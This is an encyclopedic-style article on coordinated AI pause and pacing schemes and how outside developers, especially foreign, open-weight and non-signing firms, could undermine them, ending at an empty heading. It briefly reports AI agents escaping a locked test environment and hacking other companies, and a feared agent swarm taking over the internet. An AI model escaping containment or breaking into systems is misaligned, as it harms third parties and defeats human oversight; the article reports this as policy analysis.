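# Non-participating and foreign developers in coordinated AI pause schemes

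## How an evaluation-triggered pause works and who is left out

An evaluation-triggered pause is a halt to specified work on artificial intelligence that begins when a model fails an agreed test for dangerous capabilities. The halt can cover training, release to customers and the publication of research. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, September 2023) set out the first detailed proposal of this kind. Since June 2026, senior figures at Anthropic and OpenAI have put forward related plans for slowing down together. How much a pause achieves depends heavily on what developers outside the plan do during it. Chinese companies are the usual example of such developers, but American ones can stay outside too.

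The AI models at issue are programs that developers train by running enormous amounts of text and other data through them on thousands of specialised chips. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the program, called weights, which hold nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or change its behaviour through further training, known as fine-tuning. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can restrict or withdraw that access. A developer that publishes the weights, producing an open-weight model, cannot take back the copies others have downloaded.

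The frontier is the capability level of the most capable models at a given time. As Alaga and Schuett use the term, a "frontier model" both comes close to or exceeds the average ability of the best existing models and differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. A company can therefore have a frontier model without having the most capable one.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how much harm a model could do, either in the hands of a malicious user or acting by itself. The evaluator tries to draw out the harmful behaviour, for instance by asking the model to break into a computer system, help design a biological weapon or manipulate a person. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave an outside group, ARC Evals, early access to run such tests, and ARC Evals concluded that the version it examined lacked the dangerous capabilities being tested. Nobody had settled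 what should happen if a later model had them, and that question is now less hypothetical. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.

### The five steps

Alaga and Schuett's answer has five steps.

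1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and puts safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when the model and its safeguards reach a safety threshold.

The pause in steps two and three covers four activities:

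- training and fine-tuning of the failed model and of similar models, including runs scheduled but not yet begun;
- deployment of those models;
- access to similar models already on the market, which developers must restrict (participants therefore agree never to publish the weights of a frontier model);
- publication of related research, which could help someone else reach the same capability. Alaga and Schuett lean towards stopping the research itself too, with less confidence.

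Alaga and Schuett do not say what score counts as failing. They want a high bar, because a pause is disruptive, but one that still catches the models that matter, and they call this balance an unsolved problem. They also do not define "similar". The definition could be based on architecture, size, training data or computing power, and it determines how many of a rival's projects have to stop.

Other developers can learn of a failure through a direct message, a public announcement or a third party such as a shared auditor. During the investigation, the developer isolates the model, for example by cutting it off from outside networks, and guards it more closely against theft. Rivals could in theory help, but Alaga and Schuett think antitrust and confidentiality concerns rule that out in practice. The safety threshold for resuming may be higher than the danger threshold that triggered the pause.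 The pause has no fixed end date, so a company that joins cannot know in advance how long it will be paused while non-participants continue.

Step two has happened without step three. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. An incident during a test triggered the pause, rather than a failing score, and no agreement obliged anyone else to stop.

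### Whom each version binds

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways of putting the steps into effect. They differ mainly in who has to obey.

| Version | Whom it binds | Who checks | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody; companies respond to public pressure | Whistleblowers and outside critics | Any company willing to put up with the criticism |
| Pausing agreement | Companies that sign a contract | The other signatories, through contractual penalties | Companies that do not sign |
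| Mutual auditor | Companies that give one outside auditor access to their models | The auditor | Companies with no such contract |
| Legal requirement | Every frontier developer under the law | A regulator with powers to investigate and fine | Developers outside the jurisdiction |

Here, a participant is a developer that a pause scheme binds by promise, contract or law. An outsider is a developer that the scheme does not bind but that is close enough to the frontier to matter.

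Alaga and Schuett concede that under voluntary pausing, "a single developer who does not participate might be enough to cause severe harm." The same weakness affects pauses that rely on contracts or auditors, because a contract does not bind a company that has not signed it, and an auditor cannot test a model it has never seen. Even signatories can effectively leave, since courts in many countries will not readily force a company to perform a contract, and a developer may decide to pay the penalty and keep training.

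Within one country, legal requirements cover the most developers, including companies that would never volunteer. But they are slow to create, and Alaga and Schuett worried in 2023 that models might become dangerous before the rules were in place. They regarded the mutual auditor as close to the best balance between what would benefit society and what companies might accept, with legal requirements to follow eventually. American law is still far from requiring companies to stop training. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described several recent state laws as requiring companies to set out and publish their safety practices, and called for more than transparency.

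### Four kinds of outsider

The debate is mostly about foreign developers beyond the reach of the participants' law. For example, an American statute could not compel Alibaba, the Chinese group that makes the Qwen models, to stop a training run in China. Alaga and Schuett (2023) thought the worry about China was overblown. Some newer plans exclude Chinese companies from the start. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that companies in democratic countries first agree on limits among themselves, and treats coordination with authoritarian governments as a separate and harder step.

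Developers that release open weights are outsiders for a different reason. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, publishes weights that anyone can download. If it agreed to pause, it could stop training its next model, but it could not restrict access to models it has already released, which is one of the 2023 scheme's four requirements.

New entrants are companies that did not exist, or were nowhere near the frontier, when the participants drew up their list. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, two American start-ups, were founded after Alaga and Schuett published. Judging by their leading scientists' views, neither is hostile to slowing down. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, are among the signatories that Willison (2026) lists for the July 2026 employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).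 Schulman added that he would like companies to begin designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. New entrants are often left out only because nobody has asked them to join yet, or because they have not yet been founded.

The remaining group is domestic companies that could join but decline. Any examples are tentative, because no general pause scheme was in force in early December 2026. People most often mention xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) called it "conspicuously missing" from the companies whose staff had signed the July statement. A month earlier, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had predicted that Musk "would never slow down", in an interview for Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't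 convinced*. Yet *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Musk and Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal in September. This evidence doesn't settle much, because neither employees' signatures nor a chief executive's favourable remarks commit a company to join. The companies whose staff signed in large numbers could still be the ones that decline.

Some developers fall into more than one of these groups. Moonshot is foreign and releases open weights, and because it was founded in 2023, a list of participants drawn up early that year would also have missed it as a new entrant. The overlap matters because each group calls for a different remedy. Congress could compel a domestic company that declines, and an invitation might be enough for a start-up. Neither would be enough for Moonshot, and even if its government joined a treaty, Moonshot's published weights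 would remain in circulation.

### Pausing and pacing

Much of the 2026 debate concerns pacing, which means slowing the rate of capability gains without stopping training. Amodei writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) went further and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also asked for legislation that includes speed limits.

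The distinction between stopping and pacing matters for outsiders because it affects how fast they catch up. Suppose an outsider's best model trails the participants' best model by six months. If the participants stop for three months and the outsider keeps its usual speed, the gap shrinks to three months. If the participants run at half speed for those three months instead, they make a month and a half of progress, and the gap shrinks only to four and a half months. Outsiders gain less ground per month under pacing, but pacing may have to last longer to provide the same amount of time for safety work, in which case outsiders would gain as much ground as they would under a full stop.

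The move from pausing to pacing came as people's fears changed. The best-known call for a moratorium in 2023, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, did not tie a pause to test results; Alaga and Schuett added that link. Amodei now says slowing down made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. By June 2026 the main concern was AI that builds its own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause, though it would do so itself only if other leading developers verifiably did the same, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* noted. In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international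 effort to build the tools for pacing. Amodei's two essays followed in the autumn. On 1 December, Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a November proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, falls between the two ideas. It suggests that developers track a shared measure called perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Developers would commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. Work would continue up to the limit and then stop, much as in the 2023 scheme, but the trigger would be a level of general ability, so no model would have to fail a danger test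 first.

Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure does not depend on the second stage of training, in which developers teach a model to write code and solve problems, so a company could keep improving its products without reaching the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think developers could game the measure, and they judge a simple version good but weaker than other pacing proposals. A common limit also constrains only the developers who adopt it.

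### One failed test, four companies

Suppose companies A, B, C and D are all near the frontier. A, B and C have contracts with the same auditor, but D does not. The auditor tests a model that A is still training and finds that the model can break into well-defended corporate networks without human help.

In the first week, A stops the training run, postpones the next one and isolates the model. A also restricts customers' access to an older model of similar design, which immediately costs it revenue. The auditor notifies B and C. B is halfway through training a model of about the same size and stops too. C is training a much smaller model, and whether it must stop depends on the meaning of "similar" in the contracts.

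The three can still sell products that fall outside the pause, move idle chips to unrelated projects and work on safety. But safety work can also advance capabilities. Alaga and Schuett give the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which makes it both better behaved and more useful. They suggest limiting data and computing power during a pause to keep such gains small.

D may do anything the law allows. It may not know what has happened, because the auditor's contracts let it notify only A, B and C. If the news stays private, D could be training a model with the same hacking ability and never test for it. If A announces the result, D comes under public pressure to stop, but it also learns that the capability is achievable. The participants can do little to punish D for continuing, since Alaga and Schuett, citing antitrust concerns, advise against retaliating against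 non-participants.

By week six, B and C want to restart and need the auditor's permission. D has made six weeks of ordinary progress while the others were paused, which narrows the gap between them. This effect is called catch-up. D may also have gained some of A's customers and a few of its engineers, and be moving faster than before. This is diversion, a separate effect that even a short pause can cause. If D began a year behind, its best model is still well short of the one that failed, but if it began a month behind, it may now have a model with the capability that the other three stopped work to contain.

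If D is a domestic company, a legislature could still order it to stop, but if it is foreign, the participants' government would have to negotiate or find some other way to influence it. If D published its weights in week five, an order to stop would halt its next model but would not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

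## The case that a pause lets less cautious developers take the lead

The most common objection to a partial pause is that whoever ignores it takes the lead. In the example of the four companies, A, B and C stop while D carries on. If D also takes the fewest precautions, the pause may simply have moved a dangerous capability from careful developers to a careless one. Spelled out, the argument has four parts:

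1. Some developers close to the frontier will not pause.
2. While the participants stand still, those developers will close the gap or pass them.
3. They take less care, so a dangerous model is more likely to cause harm in their hands.
4. That extra danger outweighs whatever safety the participants gain by pausing.

If all four claims are true, a pause makes the world less safe than it would be without one. People who make the argument usually state only the first three, but the conclusion does not follow without the fourth.

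A pause does net harm only if outsiders are likely enough to take the lead and more dangerous than the leaders would have been without a pause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that only the first developer to reach a certain capability matters. Without a pause, the leaders would certainly get there first, with a 10% risk of disaster. A pause would let them cut that risk to 5%, but an outsider who got there first would run a 20% risk. The pause would then do net harm only if it gave the outsider more than a one-in-three chance of getting there first. If the outsider's risk were also 10%, the pause would do no net harm even if the outsider were certain to get there first.

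All four parts of the argument are empirical. Whether outsiders will refuse depends on what the Chinese government wants and on how far laws and public pressure reach. Whether they can close the gap depends on how many months behind they are and how many advanced chips they can get. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, warns that the American lead may not last, because it rests mainly on better access to computing power. Safety tests and incident records provide evidence on whether outsiders are less careful. The fourth part is the hardest to measure, since it depends on what safety researchers could do with the extra time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would let them greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

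### Who makes the argument

Critics of Amodei's September plan were mostly worried about China. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) called slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage". Leavy sees two ways to win the AI race, producing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or reaching superintelligence first, and thinks the plan threatens both. Leavy believes China is already ahead on open weights, citing three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months. President Trump responded to Amodei's essay by saying that whoever wins AI, wins, and Leavy agrees. Vice President JD Vance had asked in a May 2025 New York Times interview whether China would pause if the United States did.

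Developers who want a slowdown accept much of this argument. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that the world could become less safe "if a slowdown simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company believes a pause by one developer would shift the frontier rather than slow it. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic urged democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

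These people fear different things. Trump and Leavy fear that China will win, which they would see as a harm even if Chinese developers were very careful. Anthropic's June warning is about carelessness, so it applies equally to a reckless company in California. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a small advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make that happen. These questions are a serious problem for the argument about China winning, but less so for the argument about carelessness, because a careless developer can cause a catastrophe without dominating anyone.

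### Catch-up and diversion

Arguments about pausing often conflate catch-up with diversion. A developer outside the pause can catch up without changing its behaviour. If it trails the leaders by a year, a three-month pause leaves it nine months behind. Through catch-up alone, it passes them only if the pause lasts longer than the original gap.

Diversion speeds D up because customers, investors and engineers leave the paused companies for it. If this raises D's pace by half, D makes four and a half months of progress during the three-month pause, and the gap falls to seven and a half months. Diversion could be the worse of the two problems because D keeps gaining after the leaders restart, for as long as it holds on to the extra people and money.

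Catch-up can happen without diversion. If A, B and C cancel their training runs but keep selling their existing models and move their engineers to safety work, D gains only time. Diversion can also happen without catch-up, and a recent decision by Anthropic could lead to this. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Holding back a release does not by itself stop training, so rivals won't necessarily gain on Anthropic's best internal model, but customers who want the newest product may buy from them instead.

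Developers outside the pause may also catch up more slowly than simple arithmetic suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". A developer that relies on this strategy has less to follow once the leaders pause, so it might progress more slowly than usual.

Leavy's first complaint, that users build on Qwen because American companies hold back their weights, is a case of diversion. The second, that a Chinese company could reach superintelligence first because American ones slowed down, would be an extreme case of catch-up, perhaps helped by diversion. Amodei's plan addresses the second complaint. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan asks Washington to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China and to crack down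 on smuggling and remote access to data centres. Such export controls do not prevent diversion to an American company that stays outside the pause, since it can still buy those chips.

### The comparison with carbon leakage

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades. When some countries tax or cap carbon emissions, steel or cement production may move to countries that don't. The regulated countries also use less coal and oil, which lowers world prices and leads other countries to burn more. Economists call the resulting rise in emissions elsewhere carbon leakage. The usual measure, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change adopted, is the rise in emissions outside the regulated countries divided by the cut inside them. If the regulated countries cut 100 million tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 14 million as a result, leakage is 14%.

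That is the average Branger and Quirion found in a 2014 review of 25 modelling studies, with most estimates between 5% and 25%. Charging imports for their carbon lowered the average to 6%. Observational studies of the European Union's carbon market have generally found little or no leakage, although the EU gave exposed industries free permits and carbon prices were low for years. On this evidence, a climate policy that covers only some countries still achieves most of its intended emissions cuts.

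Those percentages do not carry over to AI, because carbon leakage corresponds only to diversion. A foreign steelworks adds to leakage only if its emissions rise, whereas a foreign AI developer gains on a paused rival even if it works no faster than before. The price effect does have a likely parallel, because computing power gets cheaper for outsiders if participants rent out their idle chips.

AI risks may not add up the way emissions do. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a climate policy still helps as long as less than 100% of the emissions it prevents reappear elsewhere. An AI pause could prevent nine dangerous models out of ten and still fail if the tenth does the damage. AI customers can also move much faster than factories, since a software firm may be able to switch to another company's model in a few days.

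Customs officers can charge a carbon duty on imported steel, but a similar border tax would be harder to apply to AI because a model's weights can cross a border as a free download. Carbon leakage can also be negative, with regulation in one country reducing emissions elsewhere, when other countries adopt the clean technology it encouraged. An AI pause might have a similar benefit if participants used the time to develop safety methods that outsiders then adopted.

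### A model of racing teams

The objection is about who holds the lead, which has no equivalent in carbon leakage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race in which only finishing first matters.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a ceiling μ. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

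A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability a team can have, μ, determines how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, a weak team can win by dropping its precautions, but when μ is large, dropping them gains little.

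Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by departing alone. Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, as opposed to watching a rival win, is worth *se* to the team, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

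*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if μ is at least *en*. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams and with their enmity.

Knowledge of capabilities changes the answer. With μ = 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
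|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more knowledge of capabilities generally make the race more dangerous. But when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field. When capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own.

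The case in which everyone knows everything is the most relevant to a pause. The strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead takes half of full precautions. If its lead shrinks to 0.25, it takes a quarter, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. A pause that narrows the gap could therefore do harm even if no outsider ever takes the lead, because the front-runner would have less room to be careful when development resumed.

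Other results fit the objection less well. Every team in the model has the same preferences, so none is inherently more reckless than the others. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones choose less safety because they would otherwise lose, and a weak team that became stronger would choose more. If real developers outside a pause cut corners for the same reason, catching up might make them more careful.

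Armstrong and colleagues also recommend that teams merge. If A, B and C behaved as one team, the race would have two teams instead of four. With no knowledge of capabilities and the same values of μ and *e*, the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to zero, although the formula unrealistically treats the merged team as no stronger than an average one. So the same model gives some support to an agreement that leaves D out.

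These results rest on assumptions rather than data about real companies. Each team chooses its safety level once, so the model cannot show a team pausing, catching up or losing engineers to a rival. It also assumes that exactly one team wins, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that no government can step in. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some of the model's simplifications, including equal enmity between all teams and the lack of a process that unfolds over time. The model is useful for showing how competition could reduce safety, but its percentages are not forecasts.

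### Competitor clauses in company safety policies

Real precautions slow development. OpenAI's new monitoring for its Astra model adds about 20% computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival that skips such monitoring can use that computing power for something else. Two leading developers account for this problem in their safety policies, in different ways.

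OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs once it reaches certain dangerous capabilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a clause saying that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

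OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* used it to class Astra as OpenAI's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. But OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework by August, so the competitor clause may change.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. An executive quoted by Semafor saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and in a statement reported by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" but appreciated its honesty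 about doing so.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on a page updated on 2 December. Its introduction argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies would no longer be able to study safety. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to staying in line with the stricter recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

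A single outsider could erode restraint under either arrangement. Suppose A, B and C all have a clause like OpenAI's, and all keep their safeguards at 8 on a ten-point scale. D releases a high-risk model with safeguards at 3. B confirms that the situation has changed, announces an adjustment and drops to 5. C now has two rivals with weaker safeguards than its own, and follows. By the time A decides, it can argue that one more model at 5 adds very little danger to a market that already has three models with weak safeguards. Each company that lowers its safeguards makes the condition about overall risk easier for the next to satisfy. The requirement to stay more protective than D keeps all three above 3, but if D's next model comes out at 1, they may go lower too, and none of these reductions would break a promise.

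Under commitments like Anthropic's, developers may never begin to hold back. If A, B and C each promise to follow strict standards only when every relevant developer meets them, D's refusal frees all three from the start. D's presence also makes the standards more expensive to meet. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable models protect their weights against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, whereas developers inside it need not treat one another as threats.

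How easily D can release the others from their promises depends on how "relevant" is interpreted. A company a month behind the frontier would almost certainly count, but one a year behind might not. A, B and C could also make their promises conditional only on one another, but they would then have to accept that D might gain on them.

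## The case that leading developers can afford to pause without the rest

Some supporters of a slowdown accept that outsiders will continue, but think the leading developers can slow down anyway. They argue that a developer with a large enough lead can give up part of it to make its models safer and still be ahead afterwards. How much it can give up depends on how large the lead is and how bad it would be to lose it.

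### The 2023 reasons, three years on

Alaga and Schuett gave one paragraph to the worry that an American pause would let China catch up, and their best guess was that it was overblown. They expected pauses to be too short for China to gain much, and they expected US export controls to limit Chinese companies' access to the advanced chips needed to train frontier models. They also thought Chinese companies had less reason to build such models, especially language models, because the companies feared repercussions from the Chinese Communist Party.

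The point about incentives is less convincing now, because whatever Chinese companies fear from the party has not kept them away from the frontier. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported in July that Moonshot was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years.

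Export controls have held up better. Chan described Chinese developers, especially start-ups, as still short of compute (the computing power of AI chips), partly because of the controls and partly because they have less money. Alaga and Schuett already knew that Chinese firms had found some ways around the controls. Workarounds remain, including smuggling and rented data centres abroad, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*.

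How long the leaders can pause and still stay ahead depends on the size of their lead. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months in November 2026. A pause of a few weeks fits easily within that, but people now want a slowdown to provide much more time, and Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Gaining a year means that the leaders reach a given capability a year later than they otherwise would. A Chinese developer nine months behind would then get there three months before them, unless something slowed it down too.

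### Amodei's plan

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China would overtake a slower America "absolutely correct", and tentatively suggested using export controls to build a lead. With a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its own AI safe. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that as late as January 2026, Amodei considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on.

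Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of agents that is more capable but no better behaved could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

The September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

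1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei suggests METR, the organisation that grew out of ARC Evals, and compares the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone and asked governments to require it of its competitors.
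2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei expects some of this coordination to be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

None of these steps halts training. Evaluators inside a company need not slow training much, and Puel calls the measures that Anthropic took alone modest. Non-participating developers start to matter once companies in democracies accept limits on their speed. Bauschard reports Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

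Under this rule, the size of the lead limits how much the leaders can slow down, and Amodei wants chip controls to enlarge it. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes his prediction that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". If the leaders are nine months ahead and run at half speed for a year, they make six months of progress while their Chinese rivals make twelve, and the lead falls to three months. If tighter controls also hold the Chinese companies to nine months of progress, the lead falls only to six months.

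Under the plan, though, the leaders slow down at once, while chip controls take effect gradually because chips already in China keep working. The controls also make the third step harder, since China's commerce ministry took the essay as evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony", as Stan reports.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If so, the leaders could still gain useful time by pausing alone, but not enough to be safe.

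Leading American developers could pause for longer than their current lead suggests if Chinese companies rely on a "fast follow" strategy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that a slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to learn from and less valuable secrets to steal. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get through American models, smuggled chips and espionage. The more Chinese developers depend on the latter, the less a slowdown would shrink the American lead.

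### Compute as the real advantage

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published in October by the research group Forethought, measures the advantage differently. It takes the safety case for pacing as given and asks whether the United States would lose too much strategically. Pacing, in Parrack's version, might cap the compute that companies use for frontier research while they continue to deploy AI. Parrack was unsure at first, but came to think that the strategic loss looks tolerable because the important American advantage is in compute.

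The research lead is only a few months, and a rival could take much of it overnight by stealing a model's weights, copying research secrets or distilling a model (training its own on the stronger model's outputs). Parrack, citing 2024 work by the RAND Corporation, says that frontier companies are not on track to secure themselves against a hostile state. Pacing would give them time to do so. Data centres can't be copied the way weights and research secrets can, and Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. Wang puts it at roughly seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten put it at ten to one in late 2025.

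Compute speeds up research because a company with more of it can run more experiments at once and put more AI systems to work as researchers. The gain is less than proportional, since some research steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. Those two figures fit a simple rule in which research speed rises with the square root of compute, so that four times the compute doubles the speed. Applying the rule shows how far the American company could cut back while its rival carried on:

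| Research compute the American company keeps | Compared with the Chinese rival | Research speed compared with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 29% | Equal | Equal |
| 23% | 0.8 times | 0.9 times |
| None | Zero | Zero |

Parrack suggests that the United States could set its research spending at, say, twice China's and use the rest for safety and security. The company in the table would then keep 57% of its research compute, and its lead would still grow.

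The 23% row corresponds roughly to a real proposal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, have an independent auditor check the disclosures, and then shift much of that compute from improving capabilities to serving customers and safety research. Their example company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, by about a year. Under the square-root rule, a company that made that cut would fall slightly below its Chinese rival's speed and lose about one month of its lead over a year. Larsen and Dean think the extra year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to establish a more durable policy.

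So far, the record does not fit these speeds very well. A company doing research 1.9 times as fast as its rival should add almost eleven months to its lead every year. Yet in July Anthropic warned that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic blamed distillation, which would explain how a company with far less compute keeps up. Parrack's estimate may describe the coming years better than the past, because compute increases research speed more as AI does more of the research. But if distillation remains this effective, the American company's greater speed won't widen its lead, whether or not it paces itself.

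The table's last row shows why the argument does not extend to a full pause. A company that stops its research makes no progress, however many chips it has, and must rely on its existing lead until it restarts. Its compute advantage would then help it recover. At 1.9 times its rival's speed, it would need a little over three months to regain the lead it lost in a three-month pause.

Compute also determines how much AI a country can use. Parrack argues that if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers across its economy and armed forces, enough to put several AI defenders against each attacker. The ratio could rise if China put half of its compute into research and the United States spent the same amount. If China had 1 unit of compute and the United States had 9, China would have 0.5 left for deployment and the United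 States 8.5, or 17 times as much.

The figure of 17 counts the matching research only once. If four American companies each duplicated it, the ratio would be 14, and starting from Wang's seven-to-one estimate it would be 10. These advantages are still very large, but numbers matter less in some contests, such as when defenders have to find every flaw and an attacker may need only one they missed. Much of the American compute is also serving customers, so in a crisis the government would have to requisition it or pay for it.

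Parrack's nine-to-one ratio of American to Chinese chips doesn't address the risk from an American company that refuses to slow down. If xAI ignored a slowdown, its chips would still count towards the American total while it gained on the companies that had slowed down. Parrack considers whether the United States can slow down without losing too much ground to China. Even if it can, an individual American company could lose heavily.

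### Whether pacing would cost speed at all

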